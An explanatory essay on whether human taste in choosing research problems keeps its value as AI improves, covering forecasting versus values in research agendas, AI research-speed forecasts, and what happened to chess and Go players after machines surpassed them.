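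The procedure separates forecasting from valuing. A superhuman system could replace the experts and the arbitrator, but the deliberators would still choose the weights and cast the votes. Better forecasts would affect their choices only by giving them more accurate information about what they were choosing.

Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, includes among the deliberators who judge which research matters people in countries too poor to have their own research programmes, and people not yet born. He wants to avoid a "tyranny of ignorance", so the deliberators' factual errors must be corrected before their opinions count. They might still choose pure research over practical projects, either because a theoretical question greatly interests many people or because history has taught them that patience can bring practical benefits later. The geneticist Thomas Hunt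 Morgan, for example, studied fruit flies instead of tackling human heredity directly, and his work eventually led to the molecular biology that medicine now uses. But Kitcher insists that the deliberators can appeal to "no outside source of value".

Kitcher does not expect anybody to hold this conversation. He wants institutions to make the choices it would have produced. Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that nobody can know what the deliberators would choose, so the ideal can't guide anyone. The political philosopher John Rawls also relied on imaginary deliberators, but he gave them a far simpler task. They know nothing about their own circumstances, want the same basic goods and choose from a short list of principles, yet philosophers still argue about whether he got their answer right. Kitcher's deliberators represent every human perspective and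 have to consider every research project on offer.

If a superhuman forecaster tried to solve this problem by predicting how the conversation would end, nobody could check its prediction, because the conversation never takes place. There may not even be one right answer, since the result could depend on who spoke first or how the deliberators counted votes.

Keren argues that valuing democracy doesn't commit anyone to letting a hypothetical vote set the research agenda, even if its result could be predicted perfectly. Some benefits of real democracy, such as the effect that taking part has on citizens, cannot come from a hypothetical vote. An equal say also isn't always fair. When a question has no foreseeable practical use, the decision to pursue it usually affects the lives of the scientists who care about it much more than anyone else's, which is a reason to give them more say.

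Keren would keep Kitcher's ideal conversation as an aid to judgement, which is a more modest and more workable role for it. If informed people with other needs would reject an agenda, its supporters should check whether they have overlooked somebody or given too much weight to their own interests. An AI system could help by pointing out whose needs an agenda neglects, and people could then ask those concerned whether the system was right.

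### A cheap cure against a deep theorem

A single choice shows how forecasts and values fit together. Suppose a public fund can pay for one of two projects that cost the same, a search for a cheap cure for a disease of poor countries or an attempt to prove a deep theorem. In this invented example, the cure has a 5% chance of success and would save 100,000 lives. The theorem has an 80% chance of a proof, and a proof would have a 1% chance of leading to some technology that saves 50,000 lives. The expected benefits are:

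*cure: 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000 lives*

*theorem: 0.8 × 0.01 × 50,000 = 400 lives*

On lives alone the cure is far ahead. But some people want the theorem for its own sake, so let *V* be the number of lives they think a proof would be worth even if nobody ever used it. By their standard, the theorem is the better choice only if:

*400 + 0.8 × V > 5,000, so V > 5,750*

No forecast gives the value of *V*. Anyone who funds pure mathematics with money that could have gone to medicine accepts some trade of lives for theorems, usually without working it out. Most people would probably still say that no theorem is worth 5,750 lives, and many would object to making the comparison at all.

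Suppose that an AI system with an excellent record finds that the cure's chance is only 0.5%. The expected benefit of the cure falls to 500 lives, and the theorem is the better choice if *V* is more than 125. If the chance is 0.3%, the expected benefit is 300 lives, and the theorem is the better choice even for people who see no value in pure mathematics. So a better forecast can make a disagreement about values irrelevant. More often it will only change how much people would have to value the theorem to prefer it.

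| Part of the choice | Forecast or value? |
|---|---|
| How likely is each project to succeed? | Forecast |
| How many patients would the cure reach? | Forecast |
| Would the theorem lead to anything useful? | Forecast |
| How many people would come to understand the proof? | Forecast |
| Is a 5% chance of saving 100,000 people as good as saving 5,000 for certain? | Value |
| Does a life saved in fifty years count as much as one saved now? | Value |
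| What is the theorem worth if nobody ever uses it? | Value |
| Does it matter whether a person or a machine proves it? | Value |

Some of the values are easy to mistake for arithmetic. Multiplying 5% by 100,000 treats a small chance of a great success as equal to a guaranteed modest one, which a cautious funder might reasonably refuse to do. An adviser who gives each project a single score has already answered the last four questions, even if nobody notices.

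### The authority that would remain

Much of research taste is forecasting, such as predicting whether a problem can be solved, whether the result will lead to progress in neighbouring fields, and even what colleagues will find interesting. If AI made every forecast better than people could, scientists' opinions on these questions would count for less than the AI's forecasts, and researchers would lose much of the authority they have now.

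People would still have the right to decide how much curiosity is worth compared with health, whose needs come first, how much risk to accept, and whether it matters that people do the work themselves. These questions were never for scientists alone, and expertise does not entitle anyone to a larger say in them. In pure research, scientists could still claim a larger say for the reason Keren gives, which is that the choice affects their lives most.

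If a problem's importance is a fact to be discovered, a superhuman AI might see that a theorem deserves more weight than we give it, and people would have good reason to listen to its arguments. They could check its forecasts against events, but not its judgement of how much the theorem matters for its own sake. For that, they would have to find its arguments convincing, much as they do when another person tries to change their mind.

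People could easily give this authority away. A funding agency that adopts an AI system's ranking of problems because the system forecasts very well also adopts whatever weights the system used to rank them. To keep the decision, the agency would have to ask for the forecasts separately, choose its own weights, and check how much the ranking changes with different weights.

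## Is choosing problems still a scarce skill when AI agents are many and fast?

A skill is scarce when people need more of it than they can get. Taste in research problems has been scarce because few researchers have it and each can direct only a few projects. Many fast agents could change how much research gains from choosing problems well. They could also increase the supply of taste, since a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow. Taste might then matter more to research than ever, even if a person who had it would have little to offer.

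### When agents can solve almost anything

The rough formula for choosing a problem is its importance times the chance of success, divided by the cost. In an invented example, problem A has an importance of 100, a 5% chance of success and a cost of 50, while problem B has an importance of 5, a 60% chance of success and a cost of 10.

*A: 100 × 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.1*

*B: 5 × 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.3*

B is three times as good a choice, although A matters twenty times as much. Now suppose that agents can solve either problem with a 90% chance at a cost of 1:

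*A: 100 × 0.9 ÷ 1 = 90*

*B: 5 × 0.9 ÷ 1 = 4.5*

A is now twenty times as good a choice as B because it is twenty times as important, and both have the same chance of success and take the same effort. Knowing that A was out of reach used to save a researcher from wasting 50 units of effort, but with these agents that knowledge is no longer useful. Mistakes about importance now do more harm. If someone wrongly gave A an importance of 4, the mistake used to be harmless, since B was the better choice anyway. With the agents, it would lead them to pick B, worth 4.5 per unit of effort, over A, worth 90.

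The example is exaggerated because the agents in it are equally good at both problems. If their chance of solving A were only 1%, A would score 1 and B would be the better choice again. Some problems will probably always be hard for the strongest system, so somebody or something will still have to judge tractability. But researchers learned what is hard from their own and their colleagues' failures, which may be a poor guide to what is hard for agents.

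### Cheap trials and scarce attention

Both problems also take the agents only 2 units, compared with 60 for people. Someone who underrated A and started with B would lose only the short time B takes. When agents can try problems this quickly, choosing well matters only if there are more worthwhile problems than they can attempt.

People may still be unable to keep up with the results. Suppose agents prove 10,000 theorems a day and a mathematician can study two of them properly. Choosing those two takes a sense of what is important, but the mathematician can now apply it after the theorems are proved instead of before. That should be easier, because in Gangloff's study many of the clues to mathematicians' choices came from proofs. It could still be difficult with so many results. In *Terence Tao*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the mathematician Tao discuss how anyone would notice a new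 unifying concept among a lot of poor AI output.

Human attention limits research only where people have to understand the results. If agents use one another's theorems to design a better battery, people don't need to read most of the theorems. Where people do want to read them, an AI system could choose which ones to show them, if it knew what they wanted to understand.

### When every test is expensive

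Many experiments will still need scarce resources however fast the agents think. A drug trial needs patients, a telescope has a fixed number of nights, and training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Adding agents lengthens the queue for these resources, so progress depends on which experiments go first.

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), models this situation as a prioritised search. An innovator faces a vast number of possible combinations, such as candidate molecules, and each test costs money. A predictive model ranks the candidates, and the innovator tests them in that order. The paper expresses the ranking as a hazard function, which gives the chance that the next test will succeed if all the earlier ones have failed. Scientists used to rank the candidates by theory or intuition, which is a large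 part of what people mean by taste. The paper examines what happens when a more accurate AI system ranks them instead.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has 1,000 compounds, exactly one of which works. The working compound is worth £2 million, and each test costs £5,000. Testing in random order takes about 500 tests on average to find it and costs £2.5 million, so the search isn't worth starting. If a predictor reliably puts the right compound somewhere in the top 100, the search takes about 50 tests and costs £250,000, which makes it worthwhile.

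| Tests the laboratory can afford | Chance of success in random order | Chance of success with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% |
| 200 | 20% | 100% |

Going from 40 tests to 100 adds 6 percentage points in random order but 60 with the predictor. Agrawal and colleagues conclude more generally that the gains from AI may not appear unless laboratories invest heavily in testing. In the example, however, a laboratory with the predictor gains nothing from running more than 100 tests. In an earlier model of the discovery pipeline, *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022), better prediction can likewise increase or decrease the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation.

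So good choices stay valuable wherever tests are expensive, but the model doesn't require a person to make them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, give people a lasting role. They describe AI as a tool that helps scientists search rather than replacing them, and that helps more in biology, where data are plentiful, than in physics, where informative anomalies are rare. They treat human judgement as indispensable for weighing trade-offs, understanding context and reasoning from an odd observation to an explanation, especially where data are sparse. That is reasonable for current tools, but it is an assumption of their model, not a finding. A superhuman system might judge better than people from the same few observations.

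### Taste as a multiplier on computing power

The argument that taste will matter more as AI improves comes mainly from forecasts of AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. According to the research behind the scenario, progress would soon meet sharply diminishing returns without better choices of experiments, because hardware is limited and experiments take time to run.

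The same group's later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), makes the argument more precise. In simplified form:

*research effort = research taste × experiment throughput*

Throughput is the rate at which a company runs experiments, and it depends on coding and computing power. After agents take over the coding, adding more agents helps less and less, because the experiments have to wait for chips. Taste determines how much the company gains from each experiment. In the model, a median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. A company that chose all its experiments as well as that top researcher would therefore get 3.7 times as much research effort from the same throughput as one that chose like the median researcher.

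Systems with better taste could then build successors whose taste is better still, so taste would speed up its own improvement. But each further improvement takes more research than the last. The forecasters use the term "taste-only singularity" for the case in which the first effect is stronger, so that each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes less time than the one before, even without more chips or better coding.

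Suppose the first doubling takes six months. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so five take about 45 months. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so five take about 17 months, and any number would fit into 20 months, until the systems approached the limits of what is possible. The doublings got faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations.

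Sherburn's test measures taste by how much computing power a model needs to match an expert's score. A model that needs half as much as the expert has twice the expert's taste, or a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Sherburn finds that the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores show no such acceleration. This may be because experts' progress flattens towards the end of a task, so that a slightly better score counts as a large reduction in computing power. A multiplier of 2.3 would then overstate how much more a model discovers than an expert in a fixed time.

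### The current forecasts and the objections

The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher, one that makes all human researchers at an AI company obsolete, was 2031. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

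The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Extending the recent trend in research taste linearly gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. When they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median is February 2027. In the typical simulation of that group, AI systems already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The forecasters inferred that level of taste from the pace of research rather than measuring it by testing how well the systems choose problems.

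A forecast that moves by four years in eleven months deserves caution, although its authors changed it in response to evidence. They also say that only some of their model's numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the wide disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, because earlier studies relied on flawed data and models.

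The model's treatment of taste is especially uncertain. It averages taste over a company's researchers, so the person who sets the direction for everyone counts no more than a colleague who picks one experiment, which probably understates the importance of strategic taste. The model also extends the human scale far beyond any human, although nobody knows whether ideas that much better than ours exist. If taste three standard deviations above the median is 3.7 times the median, taste nine standard deviations above it would be about 50 times the median, before the model applies its upper limit.

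There are also limits on how much research can happen at once. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* includes a July 2026 report arguing that such limits could delay a runaway acceleration even if companies had millions of virtual researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes one limit, the "stepping on toes effect", in which each extra researcher working in parallel adds less than the last. This happens partly because researchers duplicate each other's work, and duplication would be worse among agents that favour the same promising ideas, as GPT-5.4 seemed to in Tang and Yang's study.

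Improving taste may also require slow experiments. *You can't skip exploration* argues that even the best reasoner in the world, inhumanly fast and with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would still have to do research to discover anything new. If researchers acquire taste by seeing which experiments are informative, a system cannot get far ahead of people by thinking alone. But it could learn from every experiment its copies run, while a human researcher sees only a few.

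These objections are mostly about how soon AI will surpass people at choosing experiments and how much that will speed up research. They give little reason to think human taste would stay valuable afterwards. In the forecasters' model, AI systems replace every researcher whose taste is worse than theirs.

### When a weaker judge still helps

A person whose judgement is worse than an AI system's might still catch some of its mistakes. Suppose that each decision is between two problems, one of which really is better. The AI system picks the better one 90% of the time and a person picks it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

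*AI right, person wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27*

*AI wrong, person right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07*

When the person and the AI system disagree, the AI system is therefore right 0.27 ÷ 0.34 = 79% of the time. A research director should follow it whether or not the person agrees, so one person's vote never changes the decision. The vote is still informative, since the AI system is right about 95% of the time when the person agrees with it. A director who can investigate only a few decisions should start with the disagreements.

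Three people can improve on the AI system's accuracy. All three are right and the AI system is wrong in 0.1 × 0.7³ = 3.4% of cases, and all three are wrong and the AI system is right in 0.9 × 0.3³ = 2.4%. When all three disagree with the AI system, they are therefore right about 59% of the time, so the director should follow them. But this happens in only about 6% of decisions, and following them raises overall accuracy from 90% to 91%. If the AI system were right 99% of the time, it would take six people, all disagreeing with it, to justify overruling it.

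Human votes are worth less when people share errors. Suppose that half the time the three all repeat an opinion from the same source, which is right 70% of the time. When all three disagree with the AI system, they are then right only about 26% of the time. This is a realistic worry because researchers in one field read the same papers. The AI system may share their errors too, since it learned from what people wrote. In the extreme case where people are wrong whenever the AI system is wrong, they never catch its mistakes.

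A person can be more useful if they know when to object. Someone who is right 70% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time about an instrument they built. If the AI system is still right 90% of the time in those cases, the director should follow that person's advice when the two disagree. This is most likely to help where people know things that nobody has written down. The advantage will shrink if agents run the instruments and keep better records than people do.

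None of this applies to the choice of values, which people are entitled to make however accurate the system is.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a more general reason to expect people to keep some work even if AI is better at all of it. Who does which task depends on comparative advantage, meaning which task each worker can do while giving up the least other work.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can analyse 100 data sets or assess 50 research problems, while a person can analyse one data set or assess five problems. In the time each takes to assess one problem, the AI system could analyse two data sets and the person only a fifth of one, so the person has the comparative advantage in assessing problems. If the person spends an hour assessing problems, that frees six minutes of the AI system's time, enough to analyse ten data sets. The person could have analysed only one in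 that hour.

The example assumes that the person's assessments are as good as the AI system's. If each assessment directs 100 analyses, and the person's weaker judgement makes those analyses 3% less valuable on average, the loss is equal to three analyses and the saving is only two. Choosing problems is a small part of research, but a poor choice wastes all the work that follows, so it is one of the worst tasks to give to a weaker judge. A person's comparative advantage might instead lie in moving samples around a laboratory, at least until robots can do it cheaply.

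The gain also depends on AI time being scarce. If another copy of the system costs 50p an hour to run, six minutes of its time are worth 5p, and so is the hour of human assessments that saves those six minutes. The gain disappears if the system needs more than six minutes to brief the person and read the answers. Comparative advantage can leave people with a task, but it doesn't make their taste valuable or ensure that the task pays enough to live on.

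### Two views of what comes next

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to think that people will be needed to choose research problems for some time. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use easily verified tasks. In their own open-ended test, leading agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. The usual noise in reviewing is unlikely to explain such a clear verdict, though rejection alone would prove little because conferences also reject most human papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

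In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't, based on early results from a new test, InnovationEval. In January 2026, Hall saw getting AI to collect data, analyse it and write a paper on a given question as a major advance, but by November it seemed almost trivial to Hall. Yet the newest models that Hall and Myers tested still mostly failed to pick better questions.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel accepts there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, but argues that AI research needs this ability much less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly want to understand concepts, and care about many conjectures only because they might lead to new theory. AI companies can measure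 what they mostly want to know, which is whether a new recipe trains a better model. Working through thousands of minor ideas would therefore achieve far more in AI research than in mathematics.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many researchers already knew its central idea, attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Persistent agents combining ideas from neighbouring areas might have done so. But Douglas knows which combination worked, while researchers in 2015 would have had to pick it out from many others or pay to test them all, which is again the problem of prioritised search.

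The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of work. Once a company has decided to make training cheaper, its agents need tactical taste, and they can quickly use results to correct their mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues are describing work in which the goal is unclear. Opinions about timing also overlap more than the headlines suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gives the same outcome about a 20% chance.

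The views conflict over whether success at measurable research will spread to open-ended research. Patel expects automated AI research to produce systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, which would include choosing questions. Developers would therefore have to improve a skill they have no good way to measure. They could try to build systems that learn taste from the long-run results of their own research, as scientists do. If that takes a long time, people who choose questions well could remain in demand for years after agents take over most experiments.

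## What happened to human players after machines surpassed them at chess and Go?

Machines have been far better than human players at chess and Go for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world Go champion, by four games to one in 2016.

The gap has since become enormous. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) notes that no person has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into chances of winning. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player 1,285 points behind can expect to win about one game in 1,600.

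### Better and more unusual moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made from 1950 to 2021. To score a move, they had KataGo, another superhuman program, choose its own move in the same position. KataGo then estimated the player's chance of winning, in per cent, after each of the two moves:

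*quality = 100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)*

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then began to rise in 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and other superhuman programs appeared.

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. Within the first 60 moves of each game, they found the move at which the sequence first differed from every earlier game in their records, and subtracted that move's number from 60. If the first nine moves had occurred in an earlier game but the first ten had not, the game scored 50. These scores tend to fall over time because the stock of known sequences keeps growing, but they rose sharply after AlphaGo.

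Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, but novel moves were still about 0.09 points worse. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that novel moves now contributed more to quality than known ones, which is true only of how much they improved.

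Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still improved. Moves after the 20th, by which point 99% of games had left all known sequences, also improved, as did replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. They also added 600,000 moves by a program to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that moves people had copied from such a program would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

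These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, though a player who had copied a different program's favourite move would still pass the first one. They also don't prove that AI caused the improvement, because every professional learned of AlphaGo's victory at about the same time, leaving no group without AI for comparison. But a sudden change after 66 flat years is hard to explain in any other way. The role of novelty is less certain. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI improved play by making players more adventurous or in some other way.

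### Who learned most

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked more closely at who improved. They used another program, Leela Zero, to score the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 professional games played between 2015 and 2019. They compared games from before and after February 2017, when the public first got a program that could beat the best professionals.

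Before that date, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, an improvement of roughly 30%. Players improved mainly by making fewer errors of ten points or more and by making their worst mistake less severe. They improved most early in the game, when a move's consequences are hardest to predict.

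Tournaments forbid players to consult programs during a game, so players must have remembered what they learned from them. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), players used to learn by reviewing top players' tournament games and discussing them with other people. Programs also gave them a win probability for every possible move. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, said that his new way of learning was to understand these probabilities.

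The benefits were uneven. Professionals under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, although the two groups had played about equally well before. Weaker professionals gained more than stronger ones, so programs seem to have narrowed the gap between them. Choi and colleagues had no data on who used the programs. Some older players surely did, so the comparison by age probably understates the effect of using them.

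Chess shows a similar pattern. Beheim cites research that found a jump in skill after Deep Blue's victory, especially among young players. Choi and colleagues describe a better-designed chess study by Gaessler and Piezunka. Western Europeans got chess computers from 1977 but Soviet players only from 1989, and the study used this gap. It found that weaker players with few opportunities to train benefited. Those machines could not yet beat the best players, so they served as practice opponents rather than teachers.

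If scientists learn from AI in the same way, older scientists, whose taste comes from long experience, may be the slowest to adapt.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A win probability tells a player that a move is good but not why. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to get at the ideas behind the moves. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Inside its neural network, each position becomes a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the form of a second list, *v*, that separates the plans AlphaZero chose from those it considered and rejected:

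*v · z (chosen plan) ≥ v · z (rejected plan), at every step of the plan*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which measures how strongly the concept is present. A concept is thus something the chosen plan consistently has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists that meet the condition, the method picks a simple one, with most entries at zero.

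Many of the concepts this produces are useless or already familiar. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept, then checked whether it did better on new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed concepts that patterns in human games could reproduce at least as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

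Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
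| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn. It then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of the opponent's king just enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen, the most valuable piece, several moves later. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the analysis.

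The results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. With four players and no comparison group, the study is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. The lessons may also have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that in the second round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

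The earlier version also describes a failure to teach one concept, which involved gaining space on the board while a pawn behind instead of trying to win the pawn back. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in another afterwards because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero prioritise such considerations differently.

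So people can learn some of what a superhuman system has discovered by itself. The study doesn't show how much they can learn, because the concepts were chosen for being teachable and the students were among the best players in the world.

### Did players become more alike?

If all players learn from the same few programs, they may start to play the same way. To see whether this happened in Go, Beheim analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, grouping them by their first two moves. The study measures diversity as an effective number of openings. Four equally common openings count as four, but if players nearly always use one of the four, the number is close to one.

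The diversity of Go openings reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change returned to its pre-AlphaGo level within a few years. No new family of openings appeared. In the 1930s, by contrast, young professionals in Japan introduced many radical new openings, most of which later fell out of use.

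The internet explains the loss of variety better than AI does. As many small communities of players merged into a few large ones, good ideas spread quickly and alternatives disappeared. Players also deferred to authority long before they had programs to consult. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of a popular opening, and professionals soon stopped playing it.

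Beheim's findings are compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because one unfamiliar move makes a whole sequence new, even if the game began with a standard opening. Play also shows some sign of convergence further into the game. In one popular family of openings, the number of common continuations grew greatly in the internet era, then shrank after 2016.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found that professionals' style has moved closer to the programs'. They measured "tension", which is high when the fates of many parts of the board depend on one another. Professionals now leave more such situations unresolved, almost as many as strong programs do. Greater skill alone doesn't explain this, because among amateurs tension falls as players improve. Beginners create a lot of it by fighting at close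 quarters.

Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to learning from AI. It began around 2008, when, they note, early programs such as Crazy Stone were appearing. But according to Choi and colleagues, these programs were far weaker than professionals, who would have had little reason to imitate them. Something else probably started the trend, perhaps the same growth in contact between players that reduced the variety of openings. The peak between 2016 and 2019 is easier to credit to AI.

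The programs also ended up playing more like people than they might have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* compares the first moves that AlphaZero favoured during training with those in five centuries of human games. AlphaZero began training with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and ended with a spread equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human first moves became more varied over time. Before 1800, people almost always advanced the pawn in front of the king, but by the end of the twentieth century their choices were equivalent to three or four equally likely moves.

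Beheim adds that AlphaZero came to play many of the same first moves as people, in roughly the same proportions, and that Go programs trained without human games also settled on familiar openings. This is evidence that very different minds can converge, but under the most favourable conditions, since people and programs were trying to win the same game under the same rules.

### Players who stopped and teams that lost their purpose

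After his defeat Lee said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." He retired in November 2019, aged 36, telling the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be something he could not beat. He had also been in a long dispute with the country's professional players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Fan Hui, the European champion, reacted differently to losing five private games to AlphaGo. He said he now saw Go in a new way, and his world ranking rose steeply.

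Go players as a group did not quit as Lee did. Beheim describes today's international Go community as the largest ever, and thinks Lee's defeat brought the game to wider attention. The records of professional play contain about 3,500 games a year since 2016, compared with about 2,350 a year from 1992 to 2015. There is no sign of a collapse in participation, though these counts are weak evidence because they depend partly on how many games the archive collects and can't show whether amateurs became discouraged.

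People also still compete against the machines, though with a handicap in their favour. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, given a two-stone handicap, became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game. That was the second game of three. He also won the third, by avoiding fights and building territory, according to 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

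For a time, chess players had another role as the machines' partners. Kasparov played the first well-known match between human-computer teams in 1998. A 2005 online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers, and two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They won because they were good at deciding which program to consult and when to investigate further, which is a kind of judgement about where to direct effort.

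That advantage did not last. As chess programs improved, a person could usefully overrule them only very rarely, and by the late 2010s most observers thought that a human partner added little or nothing. The success of human-computer teams in 2005 was therefore a poor guide to whether people would still be useful ten or fifteen years later. The success of research teams that combine people and AI today may also be a poor guide, because a research director could rarely improve on the choices of an AI system much more accurate than any human adviser.

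### Games come with a goal

In all these cases, people were learning to pursue a goal they already had. The rules of Go define winning, and a program can score any move in seconds. Players never had to ask which game matters. In research terms, they were improving their tactical taste, and even when they chose which openings to study, they judged an opening by whether it helped them win. Researchers could learn to choose problems this way only if they had a score for problems as reliable as KataGo's estimates for moves, and no such score exists for results that people want for their own sake.

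Competition also works differently in research. People can still play Go against each other however strong programs become, but once an AI system has proved a conjecture, nobody else can be the first to prove it. Tournaments protect players by banning programs, and fans come to watch people, whereas patients who need a cure don't care who finds it. The ban also gives players a reason to keep their own judgement sharp, while researchers who can always ask an AI system may let theirs decline. Go is therefore likely to be too optimistic a guide to how stronger systems will affect scientists' motivation. Scientists, unlike Go players, can however move to a question the machines haven't reached.

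People make choices that resemble choosing a research problem when they decide what they want from a game and set its rules, rather than when they play it. The player who moves first in Go has an advantage, so in the 1920s and 1930s players began to experiment with giving the second player extra points, which later became standard. They could not have learned from winning more games that a fair contest was worth having. Beheim similarly points out that superhuman programs give advice only on how to win, regardless of elegance or excitement. In basketball and baseball, statistical analysis has made teams more effective but their play less varied and, for many fans, less entertaining. If fans and players dislike that, they have to decide what they want from the sport and perhaps change the rules.

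Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called Go "the most complex and beautiful game ever devised by humans" and has asked whether an AI system could invent a game as good. Inventing such a game is closer to choosing a research problem than anything AlphaGo did, because the system would have to judge what is worth playing.

In 2020 DeepMind researchers and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik had AlphaZero play variants of chess, including one without castling, to see how the new rules changed the game. People chose the variants, but a system could probably do some of that work too, by generating rules, playing each game millions of times, and keeping the games that give both sides a fair chance and reward long study.

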